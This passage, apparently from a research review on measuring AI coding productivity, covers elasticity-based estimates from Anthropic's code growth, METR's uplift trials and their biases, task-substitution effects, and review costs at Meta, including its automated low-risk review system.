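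The surprising part of his argument is that the other elasticities give nearly the same answer. Nobody outside the company knows g, the gain in code per hour, but the eightfold rise restricts what it can be. Total code depends on both speed and time spent:

M = g × (share of time spent coding with AI) / (share of time spent coding before)

M is the factor by which code output rose. Because σ determines how people move their time, each value of σ implies one value of g that would produce exactly eight times the code. Combining this with the formula for U gives M = g^σ / U^(σ−1), and solving for the unknowns gives these results:

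| σ | Implied gain in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Researchers could produce eight times as much code under two very different conditions. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they will have moved most of their time out of coding, so they could reach eight times the code only if AI made coding enormously faster. The hours this frees would raise their overall output a lot. If code easily replaces other work, they will now spend nearly all their time coding, so a moderate speedup would be enough to produce eight times the code, and it would raise their overall output by about the same factor as the speedup.

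This is why Kwa would rather know how much code people produce than how fast they write it. In the earlier table, a tenfold gain in speed is consistent with an uplift anywhere from 1.56 to 4.60. The amount of code also reflects how people chose to spend their time, and if they choose sensibly, that choice shows how much they valued additional code.

The rows agree so closely partly by luck, as Kwa points out. The first-order effect of σ on the estimate disappears when M is about 7.4 (e²), and 8 is close to that. With 40 times as much code, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.6 at σ = 0.5, 6.3 at σ = 1 and 11 at σ = 2. Kwa expected code output per person to keep growing quickly, so the method will become less informative as the code count rises.

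The estimate is also much more sensitive to β than to σ, though Kwa fixed β at 0.5 for simplicity and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. If Anthropic's researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, eight times the code implies an uplift of about 1.8 to 1.9 for any σ between 0.5 and 2. At σ = 1, the uplift reaches 2 only if β is at least a third. Most of the surveys in the first section found that developers spend less than a third of their time coding, but those developers weren't AI researchers, and a broad definition of coding that includes debugging would push the share well above a third.

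### How much of the code is real

Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. His main worry is that a line of code written in 2026 may be worth less than one written in 2023.

AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed issues both with and without AI, and their issues had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when AI was allowed. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than about a factor of two. Code per person had reached only 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it then rose to 5.8 and later 8 times without the models becoming much wordier.

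Researchers may also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing a project's task list. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar argument in October 2025, guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. One reader objected that developers at well-run companies are still responsible for the quality of what they submit, though this objection is weaker for a small tool that works well but that nobody needs.

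Kwa's third worry is that people may spend time on AI coding because they enjoy it, while his method assumes they spend their hours where they add the most. The developers in METR's 2025 study kept using AI even though it slowed them down. Kwa thinks inexperience partly explains their mistake and that Anthropic's staff are past that stage, but he accepts that coding may have become more fun.

He tried to account for differences in the value of code by dividing it into low-stakes and high-stakes code and assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code far more. If researchers used to spend equal coding time on each, the eightfold rise implies that they now write low-stakes code about 23 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster, and the uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits he finds plausible, and from 1.84 to 2.08 if he also corrects for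 wordiness. His central guess is about 2.5.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought it plausible that a single researcher could be twice as productive, but objected to inferring so much from one number. He estimated that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times and the argument fails. At σ = 1 and β = 0.5, a 2.5-fold increase gives an uplift of 1.58. Neither Rush's discounts nor Kwa's assumption that they are small is based on measurements of Anthropic's code.

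### Do the two elasticities conflict?

Kwa rules out values of σ below 0.5. At 0.5, Anthropic's researchers would be coding 23 times faster per hour and spending 17% of their time on it. He finds a smaller speedup and a larger share of time more reasonable, and these require a higher σ. At Demirer and colleagues' value of 0.25, the same formula gives the absurd result that the researchers are coding about 270 times faster and spending 1.5% of their time on it.

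But that lower bound depends on taking all the extra code at face value. If we use Rush's 2.5-fold rise instead, σ = 0.25 implies that researchers code about 6 times faster and spend a fifth of their time coding. Both figures pass Kwa's test, so the case against strong complementarity depends on how reliable the code count is.

The two elasticities also measure different things. Demirer and colleagues' value applies to one step in a chain, such as combining finished pull requests with the effort of turning them into a project. They use it for five successive steps, with human effort fixed at each. Kwa's value applies once, to substitution between all of a researcher's coding and the rest of the job, and he assumes that people have already moved their time to suit the new tools. A company can hire reviewers or change its release process over two years but not in the first few months, so a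 higher elasticity over a longer period wouldn't be surprising.

The work also differs in that a release needs someone to approve and publish it. A researcher can often use extra code without any such step, for example by running four versions of an experiment instead of arguing about which one to try. So σ is plausibly higher in research than in product development, though neither study tested this. Demirer and colleagues observe an outcome near the end of the process but not how people divided their hours. Kwa has no independent measure of research output and no record of how researchers spend their time.

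A forecast of how many more features a team will ship next quarter should therefore be close to the figure Amdahl's law gives, or lower if the team can't move people into review. Chen and Stratton's firm-level results, where pull requests rose far more than finished issues, support this. Kwa's higher figure is a better estimate for a research group that has reorganised its work around agents, as long as most of its extra code is useful.

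### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic's estimate looks lower than Kwa's. In the April 2026 technical report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic put the acceleration of its AI progress "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI, and said the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. It hasn't published the method behind that estimate.

Kwa thinks the difference comes mostly from what each number measures. AI progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people, so faster researchers raise it by less than their own uplift. He borrows a rough formula from another researcher:

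progress speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace would need an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic published its estimate in April, and its code output in the first quarter was 5.8 times the old level. By the same formulas, that implies an uplift of 2.4 and a progress speedup of about 1.6, which narrows the gap further and is fairly easy to reconcile with "well short of" 2. The exponents are only estimates, though, and multiplying powers this way again assumes σ = 1, this time between people and computers.

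Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at the company, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. A low elasticity would produce this pattern. So could a speedup too small to show up in the index, or one offset by research getting harder.

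Seven weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In its October report, the lab had attributed its new model's unusually strong results to more computing power and investment in the organisation, according to Decrypt. The situation may have changed in those weeks, but an executive's interview remark without any measurement is weaker evidence than a formal assessment.

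OpenAI's view falls between the two. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's researchers writing code faster and running more experiments, with agents working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these counts, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. This amounts to predicting that σ in the formula is below 1. The rise in experiments is also hard to attribute to AI, because OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period.

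OpenAI also has evidence that agents help with more than coding. Posts to one of its main internal channels for technical help have fallen, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers because attendance had dropped. The calculations so far have assumed that AI doesn't speed up other work. If it made Anthropic's non-coding work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. An analyst who assumes no help elsewhere will underestimate the uplift, and could then explain the extra output by wrongly concluding that code substitutes easily for other work.

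### The missing data

The most useful missing number is how people divide their time before and after they get the tools. In the CES model, the ratio of coding hours to other hours changes by a factor of g^(σ−1), so

σ = 1 + ln(ratio with AI / ratio before) / ln g

Suppose coding becomes twice as fast and its share of the team's hours falls from 40% to 30%. The ratio of coding hours to other hours then falls from 0.67 to 0.43, which implies that σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, is about 0.36. If the share had stayed at 40%, σ would be 1.

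| σ | Coding share if g = 2 | Coding share if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 57% | 87% |

With a twofold speedup, telling a σ of 0 from one of 0.25 requires detecting a three-point difference in how people spend their week, and surveys aren't accurate enough for that. With a tenfold speedup, even a rough time diary would distinguish between values from 0.25 upwards. σ is therefore best measured among the heaviest users of agents, provided that someone has also measured how much faster those same people code. Self-reported speedups are too unreliable for this, as METR's trial showed.

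*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track how researchers divide their time, among other measures of automation. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work into six phases defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. But OpenAI classifies the text that agents produce, whereas σ depends on human hours, and a researcher may spend most of the day on decisions that involve almost no agent output.

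Time shares can mislead as well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, management had ordered engineers to double their pull requests. Under that pressure, people may keep coding when other work would be more useful, and the formula would then give too high a σ. Researchers can guard against this by measuring finished work directly. With β = 0.4 and coding ten times faster, output should rise by a factor of about 1.6 if σ is 0 and 2.5 if σ is 1. That difference is far easier to detect than the one between 1.25 and 1.32 when coding is only twice as fast.

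Anthropic could answer much of this from its own records. It could ask experienced engineers to judge how much useful work is in a sample of merged changes from 2023 and 2026, without telling them the dates, which would show how much of the eightfold rise is real. It could also publish the share of time its researchers spent coding in each period. If that share stayed near half, σ is close to 1, and if it fell to a fifth, σ is well below 1.

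## Which tasks to count when AI changes what developers choose to do

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's extra code is useful, partly because developers with AI take on work they would once have skipped, as well as doing their old work faster. An experimenter measuring how much time AI saves therefore has to decide whether to time the tasks developers did before they had AI or the ones they choose now. The estimated savings differ between the two sets of tasks even if every measurement is perfect.

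### Three kinds of uplift

In May 2026, METR distinguished between three measures. Uplift on old tasks is the time a typical day's work took before AI, divided by the time the same work would take with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work people choose once they have AI, including whatever they still do by hand. Uplift in value is the value of a day's output with AI divided by the value of a day's output before AI.

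METR gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 hours | 6 hours | +33% |
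| Value of a day's work | 4 | 5.66 | +41% |
| New tasks (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 hours | 8 hours | +50% |

The value row depends on an assumption about how much the engineer's output is worth. METR uses the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 1. Amdahl's law also gives the 33% figure. If every pull request needed exactly one document, the mix would never change, and all three measures would be 33%.

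Value lies between the other two because the engineer chose each day's mix over an alternative. With AI, the old day's work takes six hours, so a full day on the same mix would produce a third more of everything. The engineer chose a different mix, which must have seemed at least as good, so value rose by at least a third. Before AI, the new mix would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in a day. The engineer did four of each instead, so the old day's work must have been worth at least two thirds of the new day's, and value rose by at most a half.

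Economists use the same reasoning to measure the cost of living, where they can price either last year's shopping basket or this year's. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that it also applies to time if two conditions hold. The first is that producing a third more of everything is worth a third more, which fails if a team's tenth feature is worth less than its first. The second is that people choose their tasks well.

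The second condition is less likely to hold. People decide based on the speedup they think they get, and they may also use AI on a task for practice. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents too, and spends the day on six documents and four pull requests. That work would have taken 10 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 25%, below the 33% for old tasks. By the square-root formula, value rises by only 22%, less than either uplift. This kind of mistake is realistic, since METR's developers in early 2025 kept using tools that were slowing them down.

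### Work that people do only because it is cheap

The three measures differ more as AI gets faster. In a second METR example, where a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. An experimenter who timed new tasks perfectly would report that productivity had tripled, even though the value of the work had slightly more than doubled.

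The gap can be much wider for work that nobody did before. Suppose a developer wants a dashboard showing the state of a project. Building it by hand would take 30 hours, so the developer never did, but with an agent it takes one hour. If the developer would have spent at most three hours building it by hand, the dashboard is worth three hours of other work. AI has then gained the developer two hours, although timing the task with and without AI would show a saving of 29. In a 40-hour week that includes one such dashboard, uplift on new tasks is more than 70% and uplift in value is 5%.

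METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time saving suggests. The name comes from an analogy in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), in which the price of a Cadillac falls to that of a Toyota. Someone who would otherwise have bought the Toyota gets a better car, but hasn't saved the full price of a Cadillac. Cunningham also imagines spending five minutes a day on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. He would seem to be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but without ChatGPT he would not have spent his whole day on literature reviews.

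Cunningham and Whitfill draw this as a demand curve, which plots how many dashboards the developer would build against the hours each one takes. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the old hours per dashboard and the new. Timing old tasks estimates this gain as the hours saved per dashboard times the number built before AI, which is zero here. Timing new tasks multiplies the hours saved by the number built now, which for a Cadillac task can overstate the gain by any amount.

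It is hard to find out where the curve drops, which is at three hours in the dashboard example. Existing behaviour gives only loose limits. Kwa (2026) points out that if people use AI to write low-value code 25 times faster, each hour the code would have taken by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of their ordinary work. By the same logic, the dashboard is worth between one and 30 hours of ordinary work. Cunningham suggests narrowing this range by asking people which tasks they would do without AI, or by making them solve CAPTCHA puzzles for a few minutes before each task and seeing which tasks they drop. Nobody seems to have run the CAPTCHA experiment, but it would be cheap and wouldn't require anyone to give up AI.

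Task choice also affects forecasts that start from a survey of people's time. Suppose AI makes some kind of work five times faster, and a survey finds that this work takes up 10% of the week. Cunningham calculated the gain in output separately for a survey taken before people had AI and one taken after:

| Elasticity σ | 10% is the share before AI | 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8.7% | +40% |
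| 1 | +17.5% | +17.5% |
| 2 | +40% | +8.7% |

At σ = 0, people spend less of their time on work that has become faster. If that work takes 10% of the week with AI, it must have taken about 36% before, so the saving is much larger than if it had taken 10% before. Using time shares from a recent survey in Amdahl's law as if they predated AI therefore underestimates the gain when σ is below 1. This mistake is easy to make now because most developers had adopted AI tools by 2025.

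### METR's late-2025 trial

In early 2025, METR avoided some of these problems by fixing each developer's list of tasks before randomising the tasks. When it repeated the trial, developers' choices about which tasks to list undermined much of the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data an unreliable signal of how AI tools now affect productivity.

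The trial began in August 2025 and kept the original method. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers working on 143 code repositories. Ten came from the original 16, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. The median developer had ten years of experience. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
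|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero. The interval for new developers also excludes a saving of more than about 15%, at least on the tasks they submitted.

The returning developers' swing from 19% slower to 18% faster could have happened without any improvement in the tools, though METR thinks it likely that developers gained more from AI by early 2026. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, an outside reanalysis of METR's slowdown result, assumes that effects vary between repeat trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, repeat trials could find tasks taking anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, even with no progress in AI. This range is only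 a rough caution, because the assumed variation comes from other fields.

### How the faults bias the result

METR considers developers' refusal to take part the trial's most serious fault. A growing share said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. The developers who expected the most from AI are therefore missing from the data. If their expectations were roughly right, the trial understates how much AI helps developers in general. METR believes developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, and that the pay cut probably contributed.

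In METR's surveys, between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. At $50 an hour, doing such an issue by hand would have paid $1,000 instead of $100, so the higher pay evidently didn't make up for the tedium.

A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold even a few tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 4% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, which the developer withholds from the trial. The trial would show a saving of 4%, although the saving across all ten is 21%.

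But adding the withheld tasks back might not give the right answer. Some may be Cadillac tasks, which the developer would never do by hand, and counting those would push the estimate towards uplift on new tasks, which overstates value. METR notes in its survey report that the tasks in both trials probably lie somewhere between old and new. Developers who submit a task know there is a good chance they will have to do it without AI, so their lists mix what they would choose to do with AI and what they would choose to do without it. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's effect. That is convincing for the time AI saves on the work these developers now do, but less convincing for the value of that work.

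Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks they were supposed to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the average time without AI is too low and AI looks less useful than it was. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts corrects this only where the difficulty was foreseeable. The web server experiment had the same problem when freelancers dropped out, but here the unfinished tasks were concentrated in the condition without AI.

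Task times became unreliable when developers ran several agents at once. Some developers worked on one task while an agent worked on another, and then struggled to say how long the agent's task had taken. Reporting all the elapsed time, including time spent on other work, makes AI look slower, while reporting only the time spent typing instructions may leave out time lost switching between tasks and make AI look faster. The direction of the error is unclear. The trial also had developers complete issues one at a time, so it probably misses some of the benefit of running several agents.

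Other faults could inflate the apparent benefit. Some developers said they now picked types of task that suit AI, so the time saved may exceed the value gained. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who are used to AI have become much slower without it, which would also make AI look more helpful. Developers also reported that code quality and the amount of testing and documentation differed between the conditions, which could bias the result either way.

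Refusals and withheld tasks probably matter more than these other problems, which METR judged less severe. METR also thinks that the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the bias. An outside reanalysis of the data METR released gives some idea of how much the missing tasks might matter. AI saved about 6% of the time across the whole sample. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved about 25%. If half of all the work were missing and resembled the top of this range, the overall saving would be about 20%.

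This estimate is rough because the analyst tried different ways of dividing the tasks, kept one that produced a large gap, and gave no confidence intervals. More importantly, the data may contain no tasks like an issue that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, because developers avoided submitting those. The true saving could therefore be well above 20%.

### Estimates without a comparison group

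When people won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. Anthropic has done this with chatbot conversations. According to METR, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises overall productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the 17% figure is probably too high because people choose which requests to bring to Claude. A translator who gets a fivefold speedup on one paragraph doesn't necessarily do all of their work five times faster.

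Amy Deng of METR applied the method to coding agents, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. She measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, with each window counted once even if several agents were running. For time without AI, she had a language model read a shortened transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same successful output. She told the model to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

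The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. One person accounts for the top of that range, with an estimate of 11.6. The other six had estimates between 2.1 and 6.3. The person with the highest estimate averaged more than two main agents running at once and often kept ten or more terminal windows open. People who ran more agents at once tended to save more time, but the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

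Deng calls the figures a soft upper bound on real productivity gains. She checked the model's estimates against 34 human ones and found that they were typically within a factor of two to three, and that most were too high. The staff are also specialists, who would have done their own work faster than the imagined engineer. Several of them estimated their own speedup, and all gave figures lower than the model's.

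Task substitution is probably a bigger problem than errors in judging time. One person labelled eight pull requests and said that three and a half of them wouldn't have existed without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI, so treating them as worthless would nearly halve that person's apparent gain. In the most extreme transcript, two short messages produced work that a model estimated would take 785 minutes without AI, a 196-fold time saving. The user had asked an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, but someone working by hand would presumably have looked at only three or four.

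The transcripts also cover only the part of the day that people spend with the agent. If someone codes for four hours, four times as fast as without AI, and spends another four hours in meetings, the 8-hour day would have taken 20 hours without AI. The uplift for the whole day is therefore 2.5 instead of 4. This is uplift on new tasks, so the uplift in value is probably lower still.

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to finished code. It took 7,524 merged pull requests from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three models to estimate how long each pull request would take one experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those individual workdays contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier.

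The earlier figure amounts to two days out of only 101 days of work. The share was around 1% in the second half of 2025, which makes the rise in 2026 easier to believe. Its size is less certain, because on a typical pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Deng's checks also don't apply directly, since Epoch AI's models were given the code changes and not the full transcripts.

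If a day's code is estimated to take more than 24 hours to write by hand, that is good evidence that one engineer couldn't have written it by hand in a day. The estimate doesn't give a productivity factor, because the records don't include how long anyone worked. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

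METR's survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, asked directly about the value of their work. For example, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to three such questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times when the survey asked about speed.

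The estimated gain in speed was larger than the gain in value, as the theory predicts, but METR had expected a bigger gap. In its example, a worker spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would take 30 times as long by hand. The apparent speedup for the whole week would be 3.9, no matter how little the website mattered. Either few respondents do much work of this kind, or many found it hard to think about value and gave an estimate closer to speed.

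The sample is also unrepresentative. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, a far lower rate than among its own staff and their contacts, and METR paid about 70% of respondents. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial.

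Developers in that trial believed they were working 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated by as much, their reported value gain of 1.4 to 2 would shrink to about 0.9 to 1.3. There is no particular reason to expect the error to be the same size a year later, with better tools and more experienced users. But such a large recent error makes the survey weak evidence that AI has doubled the value of anyone's work.

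### METR's proposed redesigns

When METR reported the second trial's problems, it listed six ways forward, including shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Developers would accept a week without AI more readily than several months, so this should reduce refusals. The approach would do less to stop developers from withholding tasks, since one participant in the first trial held some back even at $150 an hour. A short experiment also has little room for the large projects on which agents may help most.

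Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer keep favourite tasks out of the trial by leaving them off a list. But METR expects even more people to refuse to take part, and such a trial would be less precise. If METR's 57 developers had each done one task, half of them with AI, the trial could have reliably detected only a time saving of about 40% or more, assuming times varied as much as in Google's experiment. More tasks per person would improve precision but would not remove differences in skill between developers.

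Assigning tasks again would stop developers from withholding work, but researchers would then choose the work. Another LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes running a study with assigned tasks for every new model, without a group working by hand. Engineers would complete 50 tasks with the latest agent, at about an hour each, and researchers would compare their times with estimates of how long an engineer would have taken in 2022. One suggested task is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might have taken 80 hours by hand. The study would cost about $10,000 per model.

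Estimates of how long tasks take by hand would be guesses, but the same guesses would apply to every model, so the errors would cancel in comparisons between models. The absolute speedups would be much less useful. A task that takes 80 hours by hand and one hour with an agent is the kind of work developers used to avoid, so an 80-fold speedup on it doesn't make anyone 80 times as productive.

The remaining three proposals are better questionnaires combined with time diaries, records of how developers use AI, and tests of what agents can do alone. None of them shows what developers would have produced without AI, though time diaries could show how the mix of work has changed. A more promising idea comes from METR's survey report, in which respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR suggests making the offer real by taking away people's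 access for a month with some probability, and also asking employers, since they receive most of the benefit. This would measure AI's value without having to define a task, but it would still depend on people knowing what AI is worth to them.

### What METR has run since

METR ran a pilot comparing two Claude models on a set task, and it has also tried to avoid choosing tasks by looking at what a whole company achieves. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal performance data, records of computing power and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

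Cadillac tasks can't inflate this measure much, because an unneeded dashboard doesn't make a model better. But the measure compares Anthropic only with its own past, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. The METR team is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

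The doubling is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Readers can't settle the matter themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, and much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

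## Costs that fall on reviewers and later maintainers

METR's study of Anthropic measured the progress of a whole company, so any extra time that other employees spent because of AI counted against the time it saved. Most experiments on coding tools measure only the person who writes the code. Experiments with set tasks end before review, and METR's trial on developers' own issues didn't count the reviewer's hours. If AI moves work from the author to a reviewer, or to whoever changes the code later, these experiments record a saving that the team doesn't get. The evidence is fairly good for reviewers but thin for later maintainers.

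### A queue that hides its own delays

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 50 pull requests a week and 40 arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, where pull requests arrive at random moments and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time in review, including the wait, is

time in review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Here that is 1/(50 − 40), or a tenth of a week, which is half a working day.

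Suppose an experimenter gives AI to a random half of the developers, and that half goes from submitting 20 pull requests a week to 25. The total from both halves rises from 40 to 45, and the average time in review rises from half a day to a full day. Everyone's pull requests join the same queue, so the developers without AI also wait a full day. The trial shows no difference in review time between the two groups, even though AI has doubled it for both.

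| Who has AI | Arrivals per week | Reviewers' capacity in use | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 80% | Half a day |
| Half the developers | 45 | 90% | One day |
| Everyone | 50 | 100% | Grows without limit |

When everyone has AI, reviewers have no spare capacity to catch up after a busy day, so the review queue keeps growing. A manager who relied on the trial would not know to expect this.

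Counting output doesn't avoid this interference. Suppose the developers with AI submit 32 pull requests a week, 60% more than the 20 from the other half of the team, and reviewers can handle only 50. If they review in order of arrival, they get through about 31 from the AI group and 19 from the others, so the measured gain is about 60%. But the team has gone from 40 reviewed pull requests a week to 50, a gain of 25%, and giving everyone the tool can't raise that further because reviewers are already at capacity.

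The team reaches its reviewing limit sooner if AI-written changes take longer to review. If each takes 20% longer, the AI group's 25 pull requests take as much reviewing time as 30 ordinary ones, so a trial that gives AI to only half the developers already uses the team's full capacity of 50 ordinary pull requests.

Real reviewers keep a queue from growing forever by skimming or by putting off their own coding, or the company stops requiring a human review, as happened for many changes at the firm that He and colleagues studied. The cost is then less scrutiny or less code from the reviewers, which waiting times don't measure. An experimenter can detect the delay by comparing groups that don't share reviewers, which usually means assigning whole teams to each group.

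### Meta's trials of AI-written fixes

Randomised evidence on reviewers' time is rare. The best comes from *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025), which describes two trials at Meta in late 2024. When a reviewer asks for a change to the code, Meta's tool has a language model draft it and shows the draft under the reviewer's comment, to save the code's author some work. Both trials compared a randomly chosen control group, which had no AI fixes, with a group that had fixes written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

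The researchers tracked three guardrail metrics, measures that the tool must not make worse:

| Measure | What it covers | First trial, fix visible to reviewers | Second trial, fix collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in review | Waiting for review and under review, without the author's rework | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.42% (p = 0.86) |
| Time spent | Time reviewers spend looking at the change | +6.7% (p well below 0.001) | +1.24% (p = 0.66) |
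| Wall-clock time | Publication until the review closes, including the author's rework | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.26% (p = 0.67) |

After the first trial, Meta withdrew the feature and looked for the cause. Reviews took longer when the page showed more AI suggestions, even if nobody accepted or rejected them. Engineers said they felt they had to read and check any AI-written fix before approving the change, so a feature meant to save code authors time gave reviewers more code to review.

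In the second trial, Meta left the fix visible to the author but collapsed it on the reviewer's screen, where reviewers could still open it. Authors used the fixes for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.7% in the first trial.

The second trial doesn't quite prove that the new design solved the problem. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about −4% to +5% for time in review and about −4% to +7% for time spent, so the data are still compatible with slowdowns nearly as large as those in the first trial. The engineers' explanation makes it likely that hiding the fix helped, but the measurements alone are weaker evidence of this than "no significant change" suggests.

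The added review time was also small. In the first section's example, a colleague spends two hours reviewing the change, and 6.7% of that is eight minutes. Meta could detect an effect of this size because it ran the trials on live reviews in a company with tens of thousands of engineers. A firm with 50 developers would almost certainly have missed it.

Neither trial measured how much work it takes to review a pull request that AI wrote in full. Reviewers in the first trial read short, optional fixes to code they had just studied. Google has built a similar tool that asks reviewers to approve each fix before the author sees it. According to Maddila and colleagues, Google has published how often reviewers approve these fixes, but not how long they spend checking them.

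### Taking the easiest changes out of the queue

The pressure on Meta's reviewers has since grown. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that pull requests per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that the typical pull request roughly doubled in size. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in pull requests to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now gives colleagues about three times as much code to check. The share of pull requests reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

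Meta's response was a system called RADAR, which reviews low-risk changes without a person. For most code written by AI, it works in four steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive changes, such as those to open-source code or to code covered by financial-reporting law.
2. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident in the live product, and RADAR drops any change above a set threshold.
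3. A language model reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part of the change is of a safe kind, such as deleting unused code or adding tests.
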